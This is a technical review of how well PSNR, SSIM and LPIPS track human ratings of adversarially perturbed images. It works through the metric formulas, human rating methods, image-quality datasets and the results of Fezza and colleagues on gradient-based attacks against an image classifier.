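# How well SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS match human ratings of adversarially perturbed images

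## The three scores and how they are checked against people

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, computed to make a machine-learning model err. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that assigns a label to an image, and the change is usually meant to go unnoticed by people. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) show an image of a polar bear that a classifier labels correctly before the attack and as a dishwasher, with 100% confidence, after it.

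Attackers care about visibility because if a picture looks tampered with, someone may discard it or overrule the model. Experiments with human observers take much longer than computing a formula, so papers on attacks mostly report a score that compares the attacked image with its clean original. The common scores are PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), SSIM (structural similarity index) and LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, lists all three as measures of imperceptibility and says researchers "sometimes" run studies with people.

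Defenders also want a score for how much an image has changed. Nobody can make a classifier robust to every change, since some changes turn one object into another, so a defence has to specify which changes it covers. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images, needs this specification before it can start. Most defences limit the pixel change. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used a limit on LPIPS instead, with the aim of covering kinds of attack that the developer had not foreseen.

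PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are all full-reference metrics, meaning that each needs the clean image for comparison. People outside a laboratory rarely have it.

### Lp norms and PSNR

Take an image as a list of $N$ numbers between 0 and 255, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. Write $v_i$ for the change in the $i$-th number. The Lp norm of the whole change is

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

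L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L2 is their Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest change dominates, and L-infinity is the size of that change alone. L0 is the number of changed pixels, though the formula does not really cover it. A restricted attack keeps one of these measures within a limit, called the perturbation budget or epsilon. A common budget is 8/255 under L-infinity, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 grey levels.

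Which of two perturbations counts as larger can depend on the norm. Moving every pixel of a 224-by-224 grey image up or down by 8 levels gives an L-infinity of 8 and an L2 of 1,792. Moving one pixel by 200 levels gives 200 under both. The single-pixel change is therefore 25 times larger than the all-over change under L-infinity, but about 9 times smaller under L2. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) reports that attacks with an L1 limit are strong but leave scattered odd pixels that people spot easily, at least on small images. Attacks with an L2 limit look clean but fool robust models less often, and L-infinity has become the default.

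PSNR starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

The unit is the decibel, and higher means closer to the original. Since the L2 norm is $\sqrt{N \cdot \text{MSE}}$, the same quantity can take this form:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\!\left(255\sqrt{N}\right) - 20\log_{10}\|v\|_2$$

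For images of the same size, the first term is constant. PSNR therefore falls as L2 rises, by about 6 dB each time L2 doubles, and the two measures always rank these images in the same order. Wang and Bovik (2009) write in *Mean Squared Error* that PSNR "contains no new information relative to the MSE" unless the images differ in dynamic range.

PSNR is L2 distance on a logarithmic scale, which attack researchers sometimes overlook. Tran and colleagues, for example, report PSNR but decline to report Lp distances, reasoning that their method applies different norms to different pixels.

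A more serious problem with PSNR is that it does not depend on where in the picture the errors fall, what image content they cover, or whether each pixel became brighter or darker. Wang and Bovik make one copy of a photograph by adding a constant to every pixel, and a second by randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel. Both copies have an MSE of 400 and therefore a PSNR of 22.1 dB, but the first is a bit brighter than the original, while the second is covered in grain.

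### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, built SSIM on the premise that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, so damage to local patterns should count for more than an even shift in brightness. SSIM slides a small window over both images and compares the patches inside it. Let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be the mean brightness of the clean and changed patches, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ their standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ their covariance. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives SSIM's three terms as follows.

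$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xy} + C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The luminance term $l$ is 1 when the two patches are equally bright. The contrast term $c$ is 1 when brightness varies by the same amount in both. The structure term $s$ is close to a correlation coefficient. It is 1 when light and dark fall in the same places, and negative when the pattern inverts. The local score is the product of the three terms.

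The constants keep the fractions stable where a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. Their usual values are $C_1 = (0.01 \times 255)^2 \approx 6.5$ and $C_2 = (0.03 \times 255)^2 \approx 58.5$, with $C_3 = C_2/2$. That last choice lets the contrast and structure terms merge into one:

$$cs = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The standard version of SSIM uses an 11 by 11 pixel window with Gaussian weights (standard deviation 1.5 pixels). The score for the whole image is the unweighted average over all window positions, and it reaches 1 only if the images are identical.

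SSIM is closer to squared error than its reputation suggests. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical review of the index, cites the identity $\text{MSE} = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 - 2\sigma_{xy} + (\mu_x-\mu_y)^2$, which holds inside any window. If the perturbation leaves the local mean alone, the last bracket vanishes, and substituting the rest into the merged term gives

$$cs = 1 - \frac{\text{local MSE}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

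For noise-like perturbations, SSIM amounts to 1 minus the ratio of local squared error to local variance. The difference from PSNR is that PSNR does not divide the squared error by the local variance.

### The same noise on a flat patch and a textured one

If we toss a coin at each pixel to decide whether to add or subtract 8 grey levels, every squared change is 64, so the MSE is 64 and PSNR is $10\log_{10}(65025/64)$, about 30.1 dB. Both values are the same for the whole image and any part of it, whatever the picture shows.

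When the noise is added to a perfectly flat patch, such as clear sky, the clean variance is 0, the noisy variance is 64 and the covariance is 0. The contrast-structure term is then $58.5/122.5$, about 0.48. A patch of gravel or leaves might have a variance of 2,000, which means its brightness typically differs from the mean by about 45 levels. The same noise is independent of this texture, so it raises the variance to 2,064 and leaves the covariance at 2,000. The term is then $4058.5/4122.5$, about 0.98. The luminance term is practically 1 on both patches because the increases and decreases in brightness cancel. These are expected values; in a real window, the changes don't cancel exactly.

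The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 is in the direction that visual masking would predict. Masking means that a busy pattern makes other patterns on top of it harder to see. Wang and Bovik add noise evenly across a photograph and find that it looks severe on the face and other smooth regions but negligible on textured ones, although the error energy is the same throughout. Two attacks with equal PSNR can therefore differ greatly in visibility, depending on whether they change smooth areas such as sky or textured areas such as trees. SSIM at least shifts in the right direction between the two cases.

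Researchers disagree about how far this makes SSIM a model of vision. Wang and colleagues call the luminance term qualitatively consistent with Weber's law, under which the smallest visible change in brightness is roughly proportional to the background brightness, and they call the contrast term consistent with masking. *Understanding SSIM* objects that both laws concern a stimulus against its background within one image, whereas SSIM compares one image with another. In one of its counterexamples, SSIM is about 0.62 between a plain black image and one at grey level 2, although the difference is difficult to see. The same 2-level step near white gives more than 0.9999. The masking in the coin-toss example withstands this objection, but it supports only the direction of the effect, because the derivation doesn't establish that a change scoring 0.48 is visible or that one scoring 0.98 is invisible.

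The 0.48 is also sensitive to the choice of $C_2$. On a flat patch, the score depends only on the noise and $C_2$, and the square root of $C_2$ is 7.65 grey levels, almost exactly the size of the perturbation. Halving the 0.03 in the definition lowers the flat patch's score from 0.48 to 0.19, while the textured patch's score stays at 0.98. Wang and colleagues described their constants as "somewhat arbitrary" and found that performance barely depended on them, but they tested compressed photographs. There is no particular reason to expect the same for faint noise on smooth backgrounds.

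SSIM scores also depend on the software used to compute them. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared widely used implementations and found that they use different window shapes and that some shrink large images first. Shrinking the image by averaging 2-by-2 blocks cuts the variance of the coin-toss noise from 64 to 16, which raises the flat patch's SSIM from 0.48 to 0.79. An SSIM of 0.95 may therefore correspond to different amounts of noise in different papers.

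Averaging over the image can also hide noise that is visible in one part of it. A picture that is half flat sky and half leaves would score about 0.73 under this noise, but an observer who looks at the sky sees the grain. Researchers often convert images to grey before computing SSIM, which can hide colour changes, including those made by recolouring attacks. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99 after conversion.

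### LPIPS

LPIPS replaces hand-written statistics with the internal signals of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it after finding that networks trained only to classify photographs already contain features whose distances track human similarity judgments fairly well. The computation goes like this:

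1. Feed the clean image $x$ and the changed image $x_0$ separately through a trained network such as AlexNet or VGG, two older image classifiers, and keep the activations of several layers. Each layer yields a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. A channel responds to some kind of pattern, an edge or a texture for instance.
2. At each position, divide the vector of channel values by its own length. This leaves the mix of patterns and removes their overall strength.
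3. Subtract the two normalised vectors, multiply each channel by a learned weight, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

In symbols, with $\hat{y}^l$ and $\hat{y}^l_0$ for the normalised activations of layer $l$, $w_l$ for its channel weights, and $H_l$ and $W_l$ for the height and width of its grid:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^l_{hw}-\hat{y}^l_{0hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

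LPIPS is 0 for identical images, and a larger score means the images are more different. The score depends on the network and the picture, so we can't work out a value for the coin-toss noise on paper. LPIPS scores from AlexNet and VGG are therefore on different scales, and readers need to know which network a paper used to interpret its scores.

The LPIPS weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset called BAPPS, in which people saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. The training set has about 151,000 of these triplets, each judged twice. In the simplest variant, training keeps the network frozen and adjusts only the channel weights, using a small extra network that predicts the human choice from the two distances. The weights can't be negative, because a bigger difference in a feature should never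 make two patches count as closer.

The AlexNet version of LPIPS has 1,152 channel weights. After training, 79.7% of the weights in the first layer are zero, compared with 27.7% in the last. Most first-layer channels, which capture the finest local detail, therefore contribute nothing directly to the score. This could matter for perturbations made of faint pixel-level noise, although a change in the first layer still affects the later ones.

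LPIPS was trained on images distorted by noise, blur, shifts and warps, changes of colour and contrast, JPEG compression, pairs of these in sequence, and the artefacts of 96 image-restoring networks. None of these distortions is a perturbation computed to fool a classifier, so the match between LPIPS and human ratings may not carry over to attacks. Attacks on a classifier also work by disturbing the kind of features that LPIPS measures. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) uses this connection to raise LPIPS scores with changes that people hardly see.

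### Ways of asking people

"Do people notice?" can turn into several different experiments, and they do not measure the same thing.

The oldest method is a rating scale. Fezza and colleagues showed observers each attacked image beside its original, told them which was which, and asked them to grade the attacked image as very annoying (1), annoying (2), slightly annoying (3), perceptible but not annoying (4) or imperceptible (5). The average over observers is the mean opinion score, or MOS. Only the step between 4 and 5 measures whether the change is visible. The rest of the scale measures annoyance, and a visible change isn't always annoying. Wang and colleagues point out, for example, that scaling all the brightness values of a picture is easy to see but not very objectionable. They also note that observers give the same image different scores under different instructions.

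A mean opinion score (MOS) near the top of a five-point scale is hard to interpret. If 18 people rate an image and the MOS is 4.5, half of them may have seen the change, or none may have. *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) asked 775 evaluators a similar five-point question and included, as a baseline, pairs in which the "changed" face was identical to the clean one. Those pairs averaged 4.49. Without that baseline, researchers could easily mistake a score of 4.5 for a sign of slight damage.

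In a just-noticeable difference experiment, the experimenter varies the strength of a change and records the smallest strength at which the observer reports seeing it. Of all the methods, this one is closest to what attack papers claim, since it measures the threshold of visibility for a given picture and kind of change. It provides little information about how bad the image looks when the change is well above that threshold.

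In a same-or-different test, the observer sees two images and says whether they match. Zhang and colleagues showed each patch for one second, with a quarter-second gap between patches. They also call this a just-noticeable-difference test, although it measures how often people confuse each pair, not the smallest change they can see. Of every 40 control pairs, 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise, so a perfect observer would answer "same" 80% of the time. People answered "same" 70.4% of the time, which means they reported a difference in at least 12% of the identical pairs. Any detection rate therefore needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate like this one.

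In a harder version of the test, people have to recognise the noise without the original beside it for comparison. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed participants 50 bird photographs, ten pictures in five versions each (clean, and attacked with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255), and asked whether each had been perturbed. The same perturbation should be harder to notice this way than side by side with the original, so a claim of invisibility from one set-up does not transfer to the other.

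In two-alternative forced choice, the method behind BAPPS, observers pick which of two changed images is closer to a reference. Each answer takes only about three seconds, and the method suits comparing metrics because each metric makes a definite prediction, the image with the smaller distance. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) follows the same logic and counts an attack on a metric as successful when the predicted order flips. But observers must choose even if both changes are glaring or neither is visible, so agreement on this task is not evidence of whether people can see a change. Zhang and colleagues had a different concern, that people can decide for themselves which aspect of similarity to attend to, and they ran the same-or-different test partly to check this.

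The last type of question is about realism rather than similarity. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), workers saw an attacked image and its clean original together for three seconds and picked the realistic one. If they choose the attacked image half the time, they cannot tell the two apart. *SCOOTER* (2025) has people judge whether an image is real or modified. These methods suit unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on pixel changes and may turn a red car blue. A convincing blue car passes as a photograph even though every full-reference metric registers a big change. When a metric correlates poorly with realism ratings, part of the reason may be that it measures change from the original, while the observers judged realism.

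### Rank correlation, linear correlation and cut-offs

Two coefficients summarise how well the scores agree with the human ratings. Spearman's rank correlation (SROCC) depends only on the order of the images, while Pearson's linear correlation (PLCC) measures how closely the scores and ratings follow a straight line. The example below uses five invented images of the same size, so the square root of the MSE is proportional to L2 and can be used in its place.

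| Image | PSNR (dB) | Root MSE (grey levels) | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| B | 40 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| C | 35 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| D | 30 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| E | 20 | 25.5 | 1.5 |

PSNR puts them in the order A, B, C, D, E. The observers liked D slightly better than C. With $d$ for the difference between an image's two ranks and $n$ for the number of images, and no ties,

$$\text{SROCC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

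Root MSE ranks the images in the reverse order of PSNR, so its SROCC is −0.9, though studies usually drop the sign. The linear correlation is 0.97 for PSNR and, ignoring the sign, 0.89 for root MSE. The ratings fall fairly evenly as PSNR falls, but image E's root MSE of 25.5 levels is far from the other images' values, which makes the relationship between root MSE and the ratings less linear.

Real data show the same pattern. On the 299-by-299-pixel images of Fezza and colleagues, PSNR and L2 both have an SROCC of 0.958, as they must, but PLCC is 0.962 for PSNR and 0.914 for L2. Before computing PLCC, Fezza and colleagues fitted a curve with five free parameters between score and rating. This is standard practice and should remove most of the effect of scale. PSNR and L2 carry the same information about images of one size, so the gap of 0.048 can only come from how well that family of curves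 suits each scale. A PLCC difference of this size between two metrics is therefore weak evidence that one of them is closer to human vision.

Neither coefficient shows the score at which people start to notice a perturbation. For example, a second group of observers with better screens might rate the same five images much more harshly, giving each one half the first group's rating plus 0.5. The ratings would then be 2.95, 2.55, 1.95, 2.05 and 1.25. Both correlations would be exactly the same as before, with SROCC at 0.9 and PLCC at 0.97. But the first group found image A practically flawless, while the second would find it slightly annoying. A rule such as "above 45 dB, people will not notice" would therefore be about right for the first group but wrong for the second.

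A metric can have a correlation of 1 with human ratings within each scene even when no single cut-off for visible noise works across scenes. For example, it might rank noise levels perfectly on both a seascape and a forest, while the noise becomes visible at 40 dB on the seascape and 30 dB on the forest.

*RAID* (2025) is a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. At budgets of 8, 16 and 32/255, its images have a mean LPIPS of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 and a mean SSIM of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47. Both scores worsen as the budget grows, as expected. The paper is unusually careful not to call any of the perturbations imperceptible, because a lower LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is lower. Other papers treat a particular value as the point where people start to notice, as Ghazanfari and colleagues do with an LPIPS of 0.5.

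Validating a cut-off score requires a different experiment from those that produce correlations. Researchers must fix the cut-off in advance, collect attacked images that only just pass it, and measure how often observers detect a change in them compared with how often they report one in clean images. The attacked images must cover many scenes and several kinds of attack.

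## Ratings of blurred, compressed and noisy photographs

The reputation of PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS comes from tests on photographs with ordinary damage, such as blur, noise and compression. Image-quality researchers have collected human ratings of thousands of these photographs, and they judge a metric by how well its scores correlate with the ratings. Four of these collections appear in many of the comparisons.

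| Set | Originals | Distorted images | Distortion types | What observers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 29 | 779 | 5 | Graded each image on a five-step quality scale |
| CSIQ | 30 | 866 | 6 | Arranged all versions of a photograph by quality |
| TID2013 | 25 | 3,000 | 24 | Chose between two versions |
| PIPAL | 250 | 29,000 | 40 | Chose between two versions |

The LIVE dataset contains images distorted by JPEG and JPEG2000 compression, white noise, Gaussian blur and simulated wireless transmission errors. About 23 people rated each image against its original, according to *A Haar Wavelet-Based Perceptual Similarity Index for Image Quality Assessment* (2016). The CSIQ dataset includes pink noise and reduced contrast, which LIVE lacks, and its observers viewed the images on an array of monitors.

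In *Image database TID2013*, Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues (2015) set out to build a harder test. Besides noise, blur and compression, their distortions include shifted colour channels, faded colours, blocks laid over the image and changes in brightness. An observer saw two distorted versions above the original and chose the version that differed less from the original. Each version appeared in nine comparisons per session and got a point each time it was chosen, so scores could range from 0 to 9. Volunteers made about 524,000 choices in 971 sessions.

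Each comparison awards exactly one point, so the 120 versions of any photograph must average 4.5 points. The ratings therefore can't show whether distortions are, on the whole, easier to see in one photograph than in another.

Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *PIPAL*, turned to image restoration, meaning programs that enlarge small pictures or clean up noisy ones. Some of these programs are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which fill in plausible detail that may be wrong. The ratings come from 1.13 million choices and use the Elo system from chess. If two images have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected probability that an observer prefers A is

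$$P_{A>B} = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Each choice between two images moves both of their ratings by up to 16 points, with more surprising choices moving them more. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 76% chance of being chosen.

BAPPS, the dataset introduced with LPIPS, has 484,000 judgments but no mean opinion scores. Zhang and colleagues tested metrics on triplets that five people had judged, and scored each metric by the share of people who agreed with its choice. A metric that agrees with the majority in a four-to-one split scores 80%, and random guessing averages 50%. On ordinary distortions, the AlexNet version of LPIPS scored 73.9%, SSIM 60.3%, and L2 distance, which ranks patches in the same order as PSNR, 59.9%.

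LPIPS had been trained on those same kinds of distortion. Its lead was smaller on the outputs of real programs for enlarging, deblurring, colouring and frame interpolation, where it scored 65.3%, against 59.8% for SSIM and 60.3% for L2. Training on human judgments added very little there, since AlexNet's features with equal weights already scored 65.0%.

### Rank correlations on the four rating sets

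Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, print these rank correlations alongside their own ratings of attacked images:

| Metric | LIVE | CSIQ | TID2013 | PIPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.873 | 0.810 | 0.687 | 0.255 |
| SSIM | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.727 | 0.340 |
| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.903 | 0.670 | 0.843 (probably an error; about 0.6) |

The LPIPS rank correlation of 0.843 that Liu and colleagues report for PIPAL is almost certainly a copying error. Their PSNR and SSIM rows are identical to those in *Incorporating Semi-Supervised and Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Boosting Full Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2022), which gives LPIPS 0.628 on PIPAL with AlexNet and 0.591 with VGG. That paper also gives LPIPS a rank correlation of 0.843 and a linear correlation of 0.839 on a different dataset, KADID-10k, and Liu and colleagues list the same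 two values under PIPAL.

Other tests support the lower figures. *NTIRE 2021 Challenge on Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.595 for LPIPS with VGG and 0.566 with AlexNet on the test images of a competition that extended PIPAL. *NTIRE 2022 Challenge on Perceptual Image Quality Assessment* (2022) lists the same VGG figure. LPIPS matches human ratings better than PSNR and SSIM do on PIPAL, but far less well than it does on LIVE or CSIQ.

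The PIPAL column is also narrower than its heading, because its PSNR and SSIM values come from 1,000 validation images that are all GAN output. These two metrics match human ratings particularly poorly on such images. Gu and colleagues compared twelve programs that enlarge pictures fourfold. RCAN had the best PSNR (25.2 dB) and SSIM (0.757), while the GAN-based ESRGAN came eleventh on PSNR (22.5 dB) and tenth on SSIM (0.657). Yet ESRGAN had the highest human rating, 79 Elo points above RCAN, which implies that people would choose its picture over RCAN's about 61% of the time. LPIPS also ranked ESRGAN first.

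Misalignment is part of the reason these metrics disagree with human ratings. A GAN may produce convincing fur with each hair slightly out of place, which causes a large error in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. Gu and colleagues made LPIPS less sensitive to small shifts, but its rank correlation with human ratings on the full PIPAL set rose only from 0.560 to 0.592, so there are probably other causes too.

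On TID2013, the ranking of the three metrics depends on which version of each is used. LPIPS scores 0.670 with VGG and 0.744 with AlexNet. SSIM scores 0.637 in Ponomarenko and colleagues' tests and 0.742 in *A Haar Wavelet-Based Perceptual Similarity Index for Image Quality Assessment*, which shrinks the images first. Ordinary PSNR scores 0.640, and the 0.687 in the table matches a colour-adjusted variant. SSIM's lower score is therefore close to that of ordinary PSNR, and its higher score is close to that of LPIPS with AlexNet.

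Sampling error alone makes the gap between 0.687 and 0.670 hard to interpret. If the 3,000 images were independent, a correlation of 0.670 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.69. They are versions of only 25 photographs, so the actual interval is probably wider.

A rating set with a lot of blur or correlated noise can also change which metric looks better. Zhang and colleagues found that the features of one deep network reacted more strongly than SSIM to blur and less strongly to correlated noise. Training data has a similar effect. In *PerceptNet* (2019), networks trained on either BAPPS or the older rating sets did poorly on the other.

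### Noise, blur and JPEG taken separately

*A Haar Wavelet-Based Perceptual Similarity Index for Image Quality Assessment* reports the rank correlations for each distortion type in LIVE and TID2008, the 1,700-image predecessor of TID2013.

| Distortion | LIVE: PSNR | LIVE: SSIM | TID2008: PSNR | TID2008: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.985 | 0.969 | 0.907 | 0.811 |
| High-frequency noise | – | – | 0.927 | 0.873 |
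| Impulse noise (scattered odd pixels) | – | – | 0.872 | 0.673 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.782 | 0.952 | 0.870 | 0.954 |
| All types in the set | 0.876 | 0.948 | 0.553 | 0.775 |

PSNR beats SSIM on all the noise types here but does clearly worse on blur. It also does worse on LIVE's JPEG images, where *PerSIM* (2018) reports correlations of 0.913 for PSNR and 0.957 for SSIM. *Color image quality assessment measure using multivariate generalized Gaussian distribution* (2014) reports 0.873 for PSNR on TID2008's JPEG images. PSNR's lead on white noise is less certain than the table suggests, since *PerSIM* reports 0.945 for PSNR and 0.976 for SSIM on LIVE's noisy images.

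PSNR matches human ratings well among noisy images because they differ mainly in the strength of the noise, which PSNR measures. As the noise gets stronger, both PSNR and the ratings fall. Any score that falls steadily with noise strength would do well here too, which is why Ponomarenko and colleagues try to avoid pairing two levels of the same distortion. They warn that such easy comparisons create the illusion that metrics work well.

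Blur on LIVE is harder for PSNR because the same blur lowers the PSNR of a leafy photograph by many more decibels than that of a smooth one, and observers may not find it proportionally worse. In the TID sets, the blur was adjusted for each photograph to reach a fixed PSNR, which removes much of this problem and may explain why PSNR matches ratings better there.

The same adjustment explains why PSNR's correlation with ratings drops sharply when distortion types are mixed. Ponomarenko and colleagues tuned the distortions in TID2013 to five PSNR levels of about 33, 30, 27, 24 and 21 dB, so each level has about 600 images with nearly the same PSNR. Even with only five levels, the rank correlation would be $\sqrt{1-1/5^2}$, about 0.98, if people rated every 33 dB image above every 30 dB image, and so on down. It is actually 0.640, so ratings at different levels must overlap heavily.

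Contrast changes are one source of this overlap. Observers preferred higher contrast to lower contrast, even when the increase changed pixel values more than the decrease did. PSNR is higher for the smaller change, whether contrast rose or fell.

Mixing distortion types does not always weaken the match with human ratings. On the subset of TID2013 that pools white noise, blur and JPEG, PSNR still has a correlation of 0.913 with the ratings, and SSIM 0.837. The match weakens when the mix includes distortions that look much better or worse than noise at the same squared error. On a subset of nine less common types, including transmission errors, blocks and shifts in brightness, the correlation drops to 0.597 for PSNR and 0.632 for SSIM.

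SSIM's weaker results on noise may partly reflect how the TID ratings were constructed. SSIM gives equal noise a worse score on a smooth photograph than on a textured one, which is appropriate if noise is easier to see on smooth photographs. But every photograph in TID2013 has the same average rating, which hides much of that difference. This could lower SSIM's agreement with the ratings but not PSNR's, because PSNR gives equal noise the same score on both kinds of photograph.

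### How close these distortions come to an attack

Additive noise is the distortion in these sets that most resembles an attack with an L-infinity limit, since both spread over the whole picture and can contain fine, high-frequency patterns. TID2013 includes high-frequency noise as a separate type, and BAPPS includes blue noise, which is also strongest at fine scales. Impulse noise roughly resembles attacks that change only a few pixels. The results for noise therefore give some reason to expect that PSNR will rank different strengths of one attack well, but less reason to trust it when comparing an attack that covers the whole picture with one that changes a few pixels or shifts colours.

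PSNR's poor results on PIPAL are weak evidence of how it would perform on restricted attacks, because those attacks add small values to pixels and don't redraw textures such as fur. The results are more relevant to unrestricted attacks that regenerate the image.

None of the distortions in the sets is computed from a classifier's gradients, which indicate how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. White noise does not depend on the picture, and JPEG artefacts depend on the picture but not on a classifier. A gradient-based perturbation may have a visible pattern that random noise of the same size lacks, but both would have the same PSNR.

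Amplitude is the other big difference. Liu and colleagues object that the older sets consist mainly of visible distortions, and TID2013's distortion levels support this. Its mildest level, 33 dB, corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 5.7 grey levels. An attack that moves every pixel by 8 levels has a PSNR of 30.1 dB, which is within the tested range. But PSNR can't fall below 36.1 dB with a budget of 4/255, or below 42.1 dB with 2/255, so by PSNR these attacks are weaker than anything TID2013's observers rated. PIPAL limits severe distortions, and even on its ordinary distortions, which include warping as well as noise and blur, the rank correlations with human ratings are only 0.359 for PSNR and 0.391 for SSIM, compared with 0.594 for LPIPS with AlexNet and 0.409 with VGG.

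Ponomarenko and colleagues also split their 3,000 images into thirds by human rating. In the worst-looking third, PSNR has a rank correlation of 0.538 with the ratings and SSIM 0.448. In the middle third, the correlations drop to 0.264 and 0.220. In the best-looking third, where many distortions are practically invisible, they are 0.125 for PSNR and 0.355 for SSIM.

Some of this decline occurs because correlations shrink when the range of ratings narrows. The researchers also suggest that observers who could see no difference chose at random. Random choices can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings in the best-looking third contain a real order that PSNR misses almost entirely. These ratings span roughly two points, while a rating in TID2013 has a typical standard error of about 0.13 points, perhaps somewhat more for mild distortions. BMMF, one of the 28 metrics in the comparison,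 still reached a correlation of 0.473 on the same images.

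## Laboratory ratings of 360 images from six gradient attacks

In 2019, Fezza and colleagues published the first set of human ratings made specifically for adversarial images. They suspected that metrics built for compression and transmission errors might not work for attacks, and they wanted to replace the Lp norms that attack designers relied on. Their set has 360 attacked images made from 12 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test classifiers.

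### The attacks and the viewing room

The 12 photographs show indoor and outdoor scenes with varied texture and colour. Fezza and colleagues cropped each one to 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the classifier they attacked, Inception v3. Resizing the photographs instead would have added another distortion.

All six attacks use the classifier's gradients. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

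$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $J$ is the classifier's error and $\epsilon$ is the budget. Almost every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient at each step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point, and the momentum iterative method (MIM) carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack instead look for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. DeepFool estimates the shortest route to another label, while Carlini–Wagner searches for a small change that makes a wrong label score highest by a chosen margin.

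Fezza and colleagues ran each attack at five strengths, chosen to cover the whole rating scale from imperceptible to very annoying. FGSM's budget ranged from 0.002 to 0.4. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest budget moves each value by 102 grey levels out of 255, compared with 8 for a common budget. The largest budget is 200 times the smallest, which gives a PSNR range of about 46 dB, or slightly less because pixels can't go beyond black or white. The five distortion levels in TID2013 span only 12 dB.

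DeepFool's overshoot parameter is meant to enlarge the finished perturbation slightly to make sure that the label changes. Fezza and colleagues set it as high as 500, which multiplies the perturbation by 501, more than an attacker trying to avoid notice would use.

The participants were 18 non-experts, 13 men and 5 women, with an average age of about 29. All passed tests of eyesight and colour vision. They sat in a laboratory with controlled lighting and grey walls, at a distance of about seven times the picture's height. The clean image was always on the left and the attacked one on the right. They rated the images on the five-grade scale from very annoying (1) to imperceptible (5), in three sessions of up to 20 minutes, and never saw the same photograph twice in a row.

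These conditions make a perturbation relatively easy to find, because the observers had good eyesight, had a clean copy for comparison and knew which picture to inspect. Someone who leans in or enlarges the picture could still see more than they did. None of the 360 pairs contained two identical images to serve as a baseline.

The mean opinion scores (MOS) cover the whole scale fairly evenly, except for a cluster between 4.5 and 5. Fezza and colleagues attribute this cluster mainly to DeepFool, whose perturbations are hard to adjust and often undetectable.

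### L2 and PSNR did well, L-infinity did badly

Fezza and colleagues compared the ratings with three Lp norms and fifteen full-reference metrics. The fifteen did not include LPIPS, which *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tested on attacked images a year later. Some of the results are below. RMSE is the typical error, in rating points, when a fitted curve predicts MOS from the metric score. The outlier ratio is the share of images whose prediction error is too large to be explained by uncertainty in the ratings.

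| Metric | SROCC | PLCC | RMSE | Outlier ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.275 | 0.119 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.357 | 0.138 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 | 0.533 | 0.138 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.416 | 0.152 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 | 0.613 | 0.186 |
| UQI | 0.907 | 0.901 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 | 1.12 | 0.336 |

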